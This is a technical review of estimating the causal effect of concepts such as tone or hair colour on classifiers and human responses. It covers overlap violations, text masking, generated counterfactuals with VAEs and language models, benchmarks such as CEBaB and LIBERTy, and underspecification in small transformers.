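- $X_Z$ depends only on the other properties, like an invoice number.
- $X_{C\wedge Z}$ depends on both. For example, a polite writer may call a late payment "a small oversight" where a rude one calls it "your failure to pay".

(The phrases are illustrations, since the method never has to label any words.) Only the last two parts can confound the comparison. Without $X_C$, the analyst may no longer be able to tell for certain whether the email was polite, which is what overlap requires. The effect that Gui and Veitch estimate is a version of the controlled direct effect:

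$$\text{CDE}=E_{X_{C\wedge Z},X_Z\mid C=1}\Big[E[Y\mid X_{C\wedge Z},X_Z,do(C=1)]-E[Y\mid X_{C\wedge Z},X_Z,do(C=0)]\Big]$$

Here $Y$ is the response time. The formula averages over polite emails only, changing their tone while holding the last two parts of their text fixed. This makes the CDE narrower than the CaCE. If politeness speeds up replies mainly by turning "your failure to pay" into "a small oversight", the CDE leaves out most of the effect of politeness.

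### Two numbers in place of the text

The analyst can't observe the three parts separately. Gui and Veitch prove that she doesn't need to if three assumptions hold:

1. The causal model is right. In particular, purely polite wording affects the response only through the tone that the reader perceives.
2. Overlap holds for the confounding parts: $0<\Pr(C=1\mid X_{C\wedge Z},X_Z)<1$.
3. Readers always perceive the tone that the writer intended.

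Let $Q(c,X)=E[Y\mid \tilde C=c,X]$ be the expected response time for an email with the content of $X$ and the tone $c$. The theorem states that adjusting for the pair $\eta(X)=(Q(0,X),Q(1,X))$ is enough to identify the CDE. An invented example shows why. Half of an office's emails are about invoices and half are complaints, and response times are in hours.

| Topic | Share polite | Mean time if polite | Mean time if rude | $\eta(X)$ |
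|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice | 80% | 8 | 10 | (10, 8) |
| Complaint | 20% | 28 | 30 | (30, 28) |

Polite emails wait 12 hours on average and rude ones 26, but this 14-hour difference is mostly due to their topics. Every invoice email has the pair (10, 8) whatever its tone, so both polite and rude emails share this pair. Comparing emails with the same pair correctly shows that politeness shortens the wait by two hours.

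The proof follows the same lines. Under the first assumption, both numbers depend only on the confounding parts of the text. The probability of politeness given the two numbers is therefore an average of probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, so it is also strictly between 0 and 1. The first assumption also gives meaning to $Q(0,X)$ for a polite email. No rude email has the same text, so the value comes from rude emails that match the polite one in the other two parts.

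The estimator, which Gui and Veitch call the TI-estimator (for "treatment ignorant"), has three steps:

1. Fine-tune DistilBERT, a small language model, to predict the response time, with separate outputs for polite and rude emails. A third output predicts the tone, to discourage the network from discarding confounders. They do not use its predictions afterwards.
2. Estimate the probability $\hat g$ that an email is polite from the two predicted response times alone.
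3. Combine the predictions as follows, where $n_1$ is the number of polite emails:

$$\hat\tau=\frac{1}{n_1}\Big[\sum_{i:\,C_i=1}\big(Y_i-\hat Q_0(X_i)\big)-\sum_{i:\,C_i=0}\frac{\hat g_i}{1-\hat g_i}\big(Y_i-\hat Q_0(X_i)\big)\Big]$$

The first sum compares each polite email's response time with the prediction for a rude version. The second corrects for the prediction errors on real rude emails, weighted to resemble the polite ones. With this correction, the confidence intervals are valid in large samples if the prediction error shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$. Without it, the error must shrink faster than $n^{-1/2}$, a demanding rate for a language model.

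Gui and Veitch tested the estimator on 10,685 Amazon reviews of music, with five stars as the treatment and one or two stars as the control. They simulated the outcome so they knew the true effect, which was 1 or 0. The only confounder was whether the product was a CD. They varied the effect, the noise and the strength of confounding across eight settings, and simulated 100 datasets for each.

| Estimator | Size of the bias across settings | Coverage of 95% intervals |
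|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 1.07 to 2.15 | not reported |
| Outcome predictions only | 0.08 to 0.56 | 0% to 2% |
| TI-estimator | 0.002 to 0.11 | 57% to 87% |

The improvement is large, but the intervals still exclude the true value far more often than they should. Gui and Veitch attribute this to inaccurate outcome predictions. The results also depend heavily on the second-step method. Nearest-neighbour regression is good enough in theory, but in these tests it raised the bias to between 0.14 and 0.37 and lowered coverage to between 0 and 39 per cent.

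On real complaints to a US financial regulator, where the true effect of politeness is unknown, adjustment reversed the sign of the estimate. Polite complaints were an estimated 3.8 percentage points less likely to receive a timely response without adjustment, but 20 points more likely with the TI-estimator.

### Representations that encode the concept

In theory, the two numbers contain no trace of purely polite wording, but in practice they come from a network that takes the whole email as input and has learned to predict its tone. Imai and Nakamura (2024), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, object to the third output because it encourages the network to retain the information that destroys overlap. They reanalysed 5,291 ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, of political candidates' biographies. Gui and Veitch's estimator put the effect of a military background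 at 45.7 points, and every estimated propensity score lay outside [0.01, 0.99]. Imai and Nakamura's own method, which learns what to adjust for from the outcome alone, gave 4.9 points.

Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, analyse this failure in general. A representation is the list of numbers that a model converts a text into. If it predicts the concept better than the true confounders could, it must have captured the concept directly from the words. They prove a bound of the same form as D'Amour and colleagues' limit on trimming. The more accurately a representation predicts the tone, the fewer emails can have propensity scores well away from 0 and 1.

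Their remedy is to remove the words that define the concept before the model learns its representation. To study sentiment in reviews, for example, they would mask "loved" and "hated". They prove that this preserves overlap if the true confounders satisfy overlap with some margin $\alpha^*$ and the masked text carries no information about the concept beyond what the confounders provide. Every propensity score based on the masked text is then an average of true propensity scores, so it stays between $\alpha^*$ and $1-\alpha^*$.

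The guarantee suits bag-of-words models, which only count words, because a deleted word leaves no gap. The second condition may still fail if the word list is inadequate, for example if it includes "please" but not "kind regards". In 1,000 simulations with topic models, a type of bag-of-words model, masking reduced the share of documents with propensity scores outside [0.1, 0.9] from 99.98 to 1.7 per cent. It also reduced the bias of inverse-probability weighting from 0.090 to 0.009, where the true effect was 0.5.

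Language models need word order, so Neubrander and colleagues replace each listed word with a mask symbol instead of deleting it. The position and number of the symbols can then reveal the concept, as would happen if every polite email contained one symbol and no rude email contained any. They train the model on masked text but apply it to the original text, so that it doesn't learn to use the listed words as a shortcut. They construct an example in which this preserves overlap, but they have no general guarantee. Their bound on the remaining damage depends on how much information leaks through, which nobody can estimate from data.

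They tested this version on simulated outcomes for Amazon reviews of health products. It had the lowest mean squared error in three of four settings, but its errors were not always small. With a yes-or-no outcome and strong confounding, the bias was 0.10, compared with 0.23 without any adjustment. Between 87 and 98 per cent of its propensity scores fell in [0.1, 0.9], compared with 2 to 6 per cent for the TI-estimator. The propensity scores are weaker evidence for this version than the errors are, because the training procedure penalises scores outside the target range and adjusts the penalty until about 90 per cent fall inside it.

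Removing too much information is also harmful. Neubrander and colleagues tried LEACE, a method that erases every linear trace of a concept from a representation. In the topic-model simulations, it eliminated almost all extreme propensity scores, but the bias was 0.110, the same as with no adjustment. Confounders also predict the concept, so LEACE erased them along with it.

Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, express the trade-off as a bound. If polite and rude texts still differ in their other properties by at most $\delta$ after adjustment, and the expected outcome changes by at most $L$ per unit of difference, then the bias is at most $2L\delta$. Richer controls reduce $\delta$ but make the concept easier to predict. Feldman and colleagues remove the part of each component of the representation that the concept predicts,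 and report large reductions in bias. However, they simulated the outcomes from the representation that remained, so their test could not detect any harm from losing confounders.

### When the outcome is a classifier's score

Now suppose that a classifier $f$ scores each email for the label "urgent", so that the outcome is $Y=f(X)$. What follows is a deduction from the definitions, not a result from Gui and Veitch's paper. An analyst fits a regression that takes both the concept and the full email as inputs. Let $C(x)$ be the tone of email $x$, and for any number $k$ consider

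$$Q_k(c,x)=f(x)+k\,\big(c-C(x)\big)$$

For every real email, $c$ equals $C(x)$, so the second term is zero and $Q_k$ reproduces the score exactly. But $Q_k(1,x)-Q_k(0,x)=k$, so a regression can fit the data perfectly with an effect of 0.5, 0 or −0.5, and more emails would not help to choose between them. With $k=0$ the regression does not use the concept and the estimated effect is zero, even if $f$ is a pure politeness detector with a CaCE of 1.

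Separate outputs for polite and rude emails don't solve the problem. The output for rude emails learns $f$ on rude emails and has to extrapolate to polite ones. If it recovers $f$ everywhere, its prediction for a polite email is the score the email already has, so the estimated effect is again zero.

The ambiguity remains even though human responses vary from reader to reader, because the average response is also a function of the text. Gui and Veitch avoid the ambiguity by assuming that purely polite wording affects responses only through the perceived tone. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) calls a similar assumption strong. In its example, two biographies both mention military service, but one adds that the candidate was dishonourably discharged, and readers may well respond to that addition. The assumption is even harder to defend for a classifier, which processes the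 words themselves and may score "please" differently from "I would be grateful" although people find both polite. The effect of politeness then depends on which polite wording the generator uses.

If the assumption does hold for $f$, Gui and Veitch's identification theorem still applies, because it does not require a noisy outcome. Their guarantee for confidence intervals does require noise, because it assumes that the differences between $Y$ and $Q(C,X)$ do not vanish. For a classifier's score, these differences are all zero. Imai and Nakamura's guarantee includes a similar condition.

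Statistical tests have the same problem. *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (2019) warns that standard tests of conditional independence are not sufficient for explaining a model, because its output is a deterministic function of its inputs. When the input $X$ also determines a concept $C$, neither $C$ nor $f(X)$ can vary once $X is fixed. They are therefore trivially independent given $X$, and a perfect test would find every such concept irrelevant to every classifier. *Null importance* (2026) identifies an idealised setting in which such tests agree with how the function behaves, but it requires features that are not redundant, and a concept listed next to the words that determine it is redundant.

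*I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) avoids this problem by testing each concept conditional on the other concepts instead of the full input. This makes the test meaningful, but overlap then depends again on which combinations of concepts occur. Since an auditor can run $f$ instead of estimating it, she needs either an adequate list of other concepts or a version of the same email with a different tone.

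### Apparent and real violations

An overlap violation is apparent rather than real if it disappears when the analyst adjusts only for the confounders. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) makes this distinction for documents used as controls. Irrelevant or redundant words can push estimated propensity scores towards 0 or 1 even when the true probabilities, given the real confounders, are moderate. If the true probabilities are 0 or 1, the effect is not identifiable. In the email example, the probability of politeness given the full text is always 0 or 1, so it cannot be used to distinguish between the following cases.

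| Situation | Probability of politeness given the confounders | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Every topic has polite and rude emails | Between 0 and 1 | Adjust for less of the text |
| People send rude invoice emails, but the sample has none | Between 0 and 1, though the sample suggests 1 | Collect more emails |
| Nobody sends rude letters of condolence | 1 for condolences | Narrow the question, accept bounds or write the letters |
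| The other property is defined by the tone, such as "contains an insult" | 0 for insults | Redefine the concepts |

Masking does not remove a real violation. If nobody sends rude condolences, a model can still infer that a condolence letter was polite after its polite phrases are masked, because the letter is still about a death. Imai and Nakamura simulated a case close to the one in the last row, using a treatment and a confounder that were topics with many words in common. Every estimator they tried, including their own, performed poorly.

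Propensity scores alone do not show which kind of violation is present. Extreme scores may come from a missing combination or from a representation that encodes the concept, and the LEACE result shows that an estimate can be fully confounded even when the scores are moderate. Imai and Nakamura suggest a more direct check, in which a person or a language model changes only the concept in each text and the researcher re-estimates the effect. A survey experiment then requires new responses to the altered texts, whereas a classifier can score those texts immediately.

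## Tests of generated counterfactuals against a known effect

Researchers can measure the error a generator introduces only if they know the true effect, and the surest way to know it is to build the dataset themselves. Goyal and colleagues did this in the paper that introduced the CaCE. They drew images of a single bar, horizontal or vertical and red or green, and trained a small network to recognise its orientation. Since they controlled the drawing, they could redraw every test image in the other colour without moving or resizing the bar. The average change in the network's score was the true CaCE of colour. They then checked whether someone with only the finished images could estimate the same number using a generative model.

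### One generator, two estimates

The generator is a conditional variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder compresses an image and its labels into a short list of numbers called a latent code, and its decoder turns a code and a set of labels back into an image. The labels give the decoder the bar's orientation and colour, so ideally the code holds only the remaining information, such as the bar's position.

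Goyal and colleagues derive two estimates from this VAE:

- For the decoder-only estimate, they draw a random code, decode it once as a red bar and once as a green bar, and subtract one score from the other. They average the result over many codes.
- For the encode-and-flip estimate, they encode a real image, decode it with the opposite colour label, and compare the score of the new image with the score of the real one. This also works for a single image, or for a chosen group such as the images that the classifier gets wrong.

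They compared both with two methods that involve no intervention: the raw difference between images with and without the concept, and TCAV. TCAV finds a direction in the network's internal activations that separates images with and without the concept. It then calculates the share of images whose class score would rise after a small step in that direction.

For a second dataset, COCO-Miniplaces, Goyal and colleagues pasted a cut-out object onto photos of bathrooms and showers, always at the same size and place. They chose these easily confused classes because classifiers ignored the object when the scenes were easy to tell apart. In the table, "99% / 1%" means that 99 per cent of horizontal bars and 1 per cent of vertical bars are red, or that 99 per cent of bathrooms and 1 per cent of showers contain the object.

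| Dataset | Concept share in each class | True effect | Decoder only | Encode and flip | Raw difference | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars | 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Bars | 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bars | 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Scenes | 60% / 40% | 0.13 | 0.154 | 0.078 | 0.23 | 0.723 |
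| Scenes | 95% / 5% | 0.604 | 0.543 | 0.262 | 0.791 | 0.988 |
| Scenes | 99% / 1% | 0.694 | 0.651 | 0.345 | 0.841 | 1.000 |
| Scenes | 99% / 50% | 0.328 | 0.31 | 0.291 | 0.49 | 0.944 |

The decoder-only estimate stays accurate as combinations become rare. On the bars, its error is 0.02 when no combination is rare and 0.01 when two of them make up only 1 per cent of their class. On the scenes, its largest error is 0.061, in the 95/5 row rather than the more extreme 99/1 row. Each row tests the generator on a different classifier, and the true effect changes from row to row because a classifier relies more on colour when colour better predicts the answer.

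The raw difference is larger than the true effect in every row, and about twice as large in the 98/2 row. TCAV scores are shares of images, so subtracting the true effect from them would be meaningless. But TCAV gives colour a score of 0.76 for a classifier that ignores colour, which would badly mislead anyone using the scores to rank concepts.

The encode-and-flip estimate is about half the true effect in the heavily skewed rows where two combinations are rare. In the bars' 99/50 row, where only green horizontal bars are rare, the estimate is 0.04, while the true effect is 0.39. The decoder-only estimate is close to the truth in the same row, so the error probably doesn't come from the decoder being unable to draw green horizontal bars. Goyal and colleagues note that the decoder-only estimate does better but don't explain why. It may do better because it compares two generated images, so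 flaws in the drawing affect both scores, whereas encode-and-flip compares a generated image with a real one.

### From one per cent to none

None of these rows contains an empty cell. The rarest combinations make up 1 per cent of their class, which may still be plenty for a generator to learn from. With 10,000 horizontal bars, for instance, 100 would be green.

It would be a mistake to assume that the estimates would be just as good at zero. Suppose that every horizontal bar is red and every vertical bar is green. The orientation label and the colour label then carry the same information, and at least three decoders reproduce the training images equally well:

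- One decoder takes both shape and colour from the orientation label. Flipping the colour label changes nothing, so the estimated effect is 0.
- Another takes both from the colour label. When a researcher requests a green horizontal bar, it draws a green vertical one. If the classifier is accurate and confident, the estimated effect is close to 1.
- A third treats the labels separately and draws the green horizontal bar correctly.

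This argument follows from the set-up, and Goyal and colleagues did not run it as an experiment. The email regression has the same problem, since it can fit every email perfectly with any effect of politeness. More images of the same two kinds would not help to choose between the decoders, but even one green horizontal bar would count against the first two. A real network's architecture and training determine which of the three decoders it would most resemble.

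Colored-MNIST, a dataset of coloured digits that Goyal and colleagues tested, probably comes closest to having an empty cell. Each of the ten digits has a typical colour, and the colour of each image varies randomly around it, with the spread controlled by a parameter $\sigma$. Goyal and colleagues sorted the colours into 13 groups and measured how much the classifier's ten probabilities changed on average when a digit took on another colour. The largest possible average change is 0.2.

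| $\sigma$ | True effect | Decoder only | Encode and flip | Raw difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.094 | 0.097 | 0.099 | 0.154 |
| 0.035 | 0.068 | 0.070 | 0.071 | 0.133 |
| 0.05 | 0.058 | 0.061 | 0.062 | 0.118 |

Goyal and colleagues give no counts of digits by colour, but a rough calculation is possible. They call $\sigma$ a covariance, so $\sigma=0.02$ can be read as a variance of 0.02 in each colour channel. If each channel runs from 0 to 1, the standard deviation is about 0.14, and pure red and pure yellow are a distance of 1 apart. An image of a typically red digit would count as yellow only if its colour shifted at least halfway to yellow, or about 3.5 standard deviations. This would happen about once in 5,000 images. MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits behind this dataset, has about 6,000 training images of each digit, so the training set would contain about one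 such yellow digit at $\sigma=0.02$, compared with about 76 at $\sigma=0.05$. For colours further apart, the training set probably has no examples of the combination at the smaller value.

If this is right, a good part of the 0.094 comes from digit-colour combinations that the VAE had rarely or never seen, and the estimate is still only 0.003 too high. That is encouraging, but recolouring a digit is about the easiest such task, because the colour is the same across the whole digit and the VAE can learn it from other digits. Grey hair on a young face is harder because hair colour is correlated with wrinkles, skin and hairline. The estimate also averages over all digits and colours, so a few badly drawn combinations would barely change it. The quality of the generator matters even here, since a VAE with a convolutional encoder came 8 to 49 per cent closer to the true effect than one with a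 simpler encoder.

### CelebA and the diagnostic tests

Researchers cannot re-render a photo of a real face with a different hair colour, so Goyal and colleagues used edits by StarGAN, an image-altering network, as a reference for the effect of blonde hair on a classifier that labels CelebA portraits as male or female. They chose StarGAN because earlier work had shown that it makes realistic changes to hair colour. Bjøru and colleagues later used the same network as their generator.

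In the most skewed version of the data, 99 per cent of the women and 1 per cent of the men were blonde. The StarGAN reference was 0.523, the decoder-only estimate 0.585 and the encode-and-flip estimate 0.513, while the raw difference was 0.752. This comparison is weaker evidence than the bars provide, because StarGAN also learned from photos and may confuse hair colour with gender in the same way as the VAE. It also reverses the earlier pattern. Encode-and-flip is within 0.01 of the reference in all five versions of the data, although it missed about half the effect in several rows for the bars and scenes. They may agree partly because the StarGAN reference also compares real photos with edited versions of them. If the decoder-only estimate is the better one here too, the reference is too low.

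For eyeglasses, Goyal and colleagues had no reference and show examples instead. In one, the classifier was trained on data in which 95 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men wore glasses. Removing the glasses from a portrait lowered the probability of "woman" from 0.88 to 0.40. The drop is in the direction expected from such training, but checking the size of the effect would require a second photo of the same person.

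Most auditors do not know the true effect, so Goyal and colleagues propose two diagnostic tests that do not require it. The first uses the class label itself as the concept. Turning a 3 into an 8 should greatly change the output of any decent digit classifier, so a small estimate would suggest that the generator is weak. On the coloured digits, the average effect was 0.152 out of a possible 0.2. The second test adds a meaningless dummy concept to each image with a probability of 0.5. Its estimated effect should be close to zero, and it was 0.003. Goyal and colleagues caution that a generator can pass both tests and still give a wrong estimate, but failing either one suggests that the estimate is badly wrong.

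A generator can also pass both tests even if it handles missing combinations badly. Turning a 3 into an 8 without changing its colour often requires an 8 in an unusual colour. If the decoder gives the 8 its typical colour instead, the classifier's output still changes a lot, so the generator passes the first test. In the second test, the dummy concept occurs equally often with every digit, so there is no rare combination to get wrong. Adding the dummy concept to some digits more often than others would create rare combinations, but the classifier might then learn to use the concept, and the concept's true effect would no longer be zero.

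### Generators that supply a more common combination

Photo editing can produce an error similar to that of the decoder that draws a green vertical bar instead of a green horizontal one. *Counterfactual Image Editing* (Pan and Bareinboim, 2024) describes a collection of portraits in which older people tend to be men and younger people tend to be women. If a user asks for an older version of a young woman, an editing method that ignores causal relations may return an older man. It may also fail to add the grey hair that usually comes with age. An estimate of age's effect based on these edits would include an effect of gender.

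This can happen even when no combination of concepts is missing. In the numerical model that accompanies the example, older women make up 24 per cent of the population, and the rarest combination of age, gender and hair colour has a probability of 3.2 per cent. Pan and Bareinboim present their edited faces as preliminary evidence, so the faces show that the problem can occur but not how often it does.

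They also prove that the problem has no complete solution. Images and their labels almost never determine what the counterfactual image would have been, even if we also know which concepts cause which others. Their own method aims only to preserve the features the user cares about. A generator that turns older women into men makes errors on some training photos when older women are merely uncommon, but if the training data contained no older women, nothing in it would correct the generator.

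Bjøru and colleagues rely on StarGAN's training to keep concepts separate. During training, concept classifiers must recognise the requested concepts in the edited photo, and reversing the edit must recover the original. The researchers argue that this training discourages a generator with separate labels for youth and grey hair from confusing the two. However, the classifiers also learn from photos, and if few of those photos show young people with grey hair, the classifiers may accept a poor imitation of that combination.

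Bjøru and colleagues inspect samples of the generated images to check that the edits change only what they should. A viewer would notice a change of gender but could easily miss a subtler one. The researchers note, for example, that CelebA labels people only as young or old, so an edit meant to leave age alone may make someone on the borderline look younger. A change in the classifier's label may then be due to this slight shift in age and not to the concept under study. The researchers assume the problem is negligible for the photos they chose, but expect it to matter more generally.

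One of their results depends on an unusual combination, stubble on young women. They estimate how often adding a "5 o'clock shadow", or stubble, would change a second classifier's label from unattractive to attractive. The probability is 0.139 for young women and 0.117 for young men. Their table has a dash instead of a probability for removing stubble from young women, probably because no woman in that group had any. StarGAN must therefore have had few examples, if any, of young women with stubble. Without a known effect to compare with, it is impossible to tell whether the classifier responds to stubble on women in this way or the edit changed something else about the face.

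### Human edits and their limits

The first such benchmark for text was CEBaB, a set of human-edited restaurant reviews from Abraham and colleagues. Gao and Chen (2024) report in *MCCE* that the edits expanded 2,299 original reviews to 15,089 texts. Each text is labeled positive, negative or unknown for food, service, ambiance and noise, which gives 81 possible combinations. Human editors are well suited to rare combinations because they can write a review that praises the noise level and criticizes everything else without having read one like it.

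Gao and Chen also tested a crude form of matching, which replaces the edited review with a randomly chosen real one that has the desired labels. They hid one of the four concepts because they were studying what happens when some concepts lack labels. For a classifier based on the language model BERT, matching had an average error of 1.52, compared with 1.10 for a logistic regression on the remaining labels.

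Gat and colleagues found that counterfactuals written by a language model gave better estimates on CEBaB than matching did. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) doubt that this result carries over to other settings. They argue that people and language models both write counterfactuals by making the smallest edit that changes the concept. A language model can therefore do well on CEBaB by imitating human editors, even if the process that produced the reviews would have led to a different text.

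### LIBERTy

Toker and colleagues replaced the human editors with explicit equations. Their benchmark has three datasets: interviews with nurses, used to predict workplace violence; patients' forum posts, used to tell migraine, sinusitis and influenza apart; and personal statements by job applicants, used to rate their quality. In each one, equations determine how the concepts depend on each other. For example, whether an applicant has done volunteer work, $V$, depends on education, $E$, which runs from 0 to 3, and socioeconomic status, $S$, which runs from 0 to 2:

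$$V = \min\big(1, \max(0, \text{round}(0.2E + 0.3S + \epsilon_V))\big)$$

The noise term $\epsilon_V$ stands for everything else that affects volunteering. The procedure is as follows:

1. Draw values for the noise terms and compute the concepts.
2. Choose a persona, such as an applicant's reasons for choosing a career, and a template based on the structure of a real text.
3. Have the language model GPT-4o write the text, with its settings fixed so that it makes no random choices of words.
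4. For the counterfactual, change one concept and recompute every concept that depends on it, keeping the same noise, persona and template. GPT-4o then writes a new text.

Changing an applicant's education may also change their status and volunteer work. The resulting effect includes any effects that pass through these other concepts, whereas an edit that holds all other concepts fixed captures only the direct effect of education.

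The test sets contain between 932 and 1,317 pairs of texts. Toker and colleagues used them to explain five models. They fine-tuned three smaller models, DeBERTa, T5 and Qwen-2.5, on texts from the benchmark, and prompted Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o without fine-tuning them. They report two measures. Error distance is the average of three measures of the distance between the estimated and true effects, and 0 is perfect. Order-faithfulness is how often the explanation correctly identifies which of two concept changes raises a class's score more. A score of 1 is perfect, and guessing would give about 0.5 if ties are rare.

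| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching by a model fine-tuned on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching by predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching by predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching by general sentence similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching by a model without fine-tuning | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Counterfactuals written by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |

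All five matching methods beat the generated counterfactuals, the reverse of the result on CEBaB. The best method matches examples by their similarity according to a DeBERTa model that Toker and colleagues fine-tuned to predict the same labels as the classifier. Its error is 0.16 when the classifier is also a fine-tuned DeBERTa but 0.48 when the classifier is GPT-4o, so some of its success may come from the similarity between the two models.

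Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the counterfactuals, and its prompt may have put it at a slight disadvantage. Toker and colleagues tried four prompts and chose one that names the concepts that may change and those that must not. In their table, another prompt does better on both measures, with an error of 0.54 against 0.57 and an order-faithfulness of 0.58 against 0.54, although they describe the chosen prompt as the best. The difference is too small to change the ranking.

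More importantly, the benchmark's true effect is exact for a generator that includes GPT-4o, and GPT-4o changes more than the concepts when it rewrites a text. In one published example, the only concept that changes is the applicant's socioeconomic status, from low to medium, but the new statement also claims that she has led teams and increased client engagement, which the original does not mention. A classifier that rates applicants might well rate her higher for those claims, and the benchmark would count the increase as an effect of socioeconomic status. Matching methods have an advantage here because GPT-4o also wrote the texts they retrieve.

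Thirteen human annotators rated the counterfactuals 4.44 out of 5 for plausibility. They could find or infer 94.2 per cent of the concept values in the texts, but only 84.7 per cent in the personal statements. Some of the reference counterfactuals for job applicants may therefore not express the concept that was supposed to change.

### Rare combinations in LIBERTy

In LIBERTy's equations, every concept that depends on others also has an unbounded noise term, so each of its values has a nonzero probability whatever the other concepts are. LIBERTy therefore has no structural violations. An applicant with only a high-school education and low socioeconomic status can do volunteer work, but the noise term for volunteering, $\epsilon_V$, would have to be 0.85 above its mean. The paper gives the spread of $\epsilon_V$ as 0.2. The probability is about 1 in 100,000 if that number is a standard deviation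 and about 3 in 100 if it is a variance.

Chance violations, by contrast, are unavoidable. The eight concepts in the personal statements, not counting the label, have 3,456 possible combinations. Toker and colleagues set aside about 1,500 texts for training and testing the classifiers and 500 for the explanation methods, so at least 85 per cent of the combinations must be missing from those 500 texts.

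Toker and colleagues chose three concept changes at random for each test text, and they don't mention excluding combinations that are absent from the training data. The changes can therefore produce the unlikely volunteer described above. Changes to concepts early in the causal chain are less likely to create odd combinations, because the equations adjust the later concepts to fit. The published results are averages over all the changes, so they don't show whether errors are larger for rare combinations.

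When no text has the required combination, the method that matches predicted concept values allows a mismatch on one other concept. The other four methods return the three most similar texts with the new concept value, even if none is very similar. If the 500 texts include no volunteer with a high-school education and low status, the nearest match might be a volunteer with a university degree. The difference in scores would then include the effect of the degree, and nothing would indicate that the match was poor.

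## Simulations of models queried outside their training data

Even a perfect counterfactual input can fall where the classifier had no training data. A simulation can separate this problem from the generator's errors by using two binary concepts, $A$ and $B$, that always agree in the training data. Half the examples have both concepts and the label 1, and the other half have neither and the label 0. The rules "output $A$" and "output $B$" both fit every example and differ only on inputs with exactly one of the concepts, which never occur in training.

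| $A$ | $B$ | In the training data? | "Output $A$" | "Output $B$" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | No | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | No | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a researcher can produce flawless inputs of all four kinds. Under the first rule, switching $A$ on always raises the output from 0 to 1, so the CaCE of $A$ is 1. Under the second rule it is 0. Other functions also fit the training data. If $f(a,b)$ is the score for an input with $A=a$ and $B=b$, training fixes $f(1,1)=1$ and $f(0,0)=0$, and

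$$\text{CaCE}(A)=\tfrac12\big[f(1,1)-f(0,1)\big]+\tfrac12\big[f(1,0)-f(0,0)\big]=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\big[f(1,0)-f(0,1)\big]$$

The effect of $A$ can therefore be anything from 0 to 1. The same calculation for $B$ gives $\tfrac12-\tfrac12[f(1,0)-f(0,1)]$, so the two effects always add up to 1. The training data determine this sum, but not the size of each effect.

Once training is over, the researcher can score the two missing combinations and calculate the effect exactly. But she can't know from the data which function training will produce. That depends on the network's architecture, its random initial weights, the order of the examples and any regularisation (a penalty or similar device that discourages complicated solutions). Models with similar accuracy on validation data can differ substantially on other kinds of data, a problem machine-learning researchers call underspecification. *Accounting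 for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) notes that the difference often comes from the random seed alone, the number that determines the random choices made in training.

### Counting brackets or checking their order

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment similar to the two-rule example. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Every training string either was properly nested, like `(())`, or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, like `(()`. A network could therefore classify every training string correctly by checking the nesting or just by counting. The missing combination was a string with equal numbers in the wrong order, like `))((`. The fourth combination, a nested string with unequal numbers, is impossible.

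All the networks reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on new strings of the familiar kinds. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues then gave them 1,000 strings with equal numbers but incorrect nesting. Sixty-six networks accepted every string, consistent with the counting rule. Twenty-eight rejected at least 90 per cent, but only three of those rejected every string. Since the networks accept nearly all properly nested strings, the share of these strings that a network rejects is roughly the effect of breaking the nesting without changing the counts. This effect ranged from 0 to 1 across the networks, although their accuracy on familiar strings was almost the same.

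Architecture accounted for much of the variation. Of the 66 pure counters, 61 had one layer, none had two and five had three. All the LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a string one symbol at a time, rejected more than 60 per cent of the unseen strings. Weight decay, a form of regularisation that pulls the weights towards zero, favoured counting in networks with one or three layers but nesting in those with two.

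Even within a single configuration, changing only the initial weights or only the order of the training examples often changed the share of rejected strings by at least 10 percentage points, and in the most extreme case by more than 90. Each range comes from only three seeds, so more seeds could widen the ranges but not narrow them.

Eighteen networks followed a third rule on the unseen strings, accepting any that began with an opening bracket. They can't have relied on this rule for familiar strings, because it would have misclassified half of those they had to reject. All eighteen had one layer and no weight decay. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training and that the networks learned to suppress it only on familiar kinds of string. If so, the score of an off-manifold input can come from a mechanism that has no detectable influence on ordinary inputs.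 This is a more serious problem for an explanation than a choice between two rules that both fit the training data.

The networks' behaviour on unseen strings was still partly predictable from familiar ones. Some networks with two or three layers had an attention head (a component that weights different parts of the input) whose weights on familiar strings distinguished the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. Of these networks, 96 per cent rejected more than half of the unseen strings. But about a third of the networks that rejected more than half had no such head.

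Networks trained on English show a similar split. English speakers turn "The dog that can bark will sleep" into a question by moving "will" to the front. A network trained on simpler sentences may instead learn to move the first auxiliary verb, here "can". *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) reports results for 50 seeds on each of several mixtures of training sentences. When the mixture supported both rules, the runs that stabilised clustered around 100 or 0 per cent accuracy on unseen sentence types. Model size also matters. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), three-layer models clustered around 70 per cent on one mixture. Most six-layer models reached 100 per cent on that mixture but some scored 0, so their average would describe hardly any of them.

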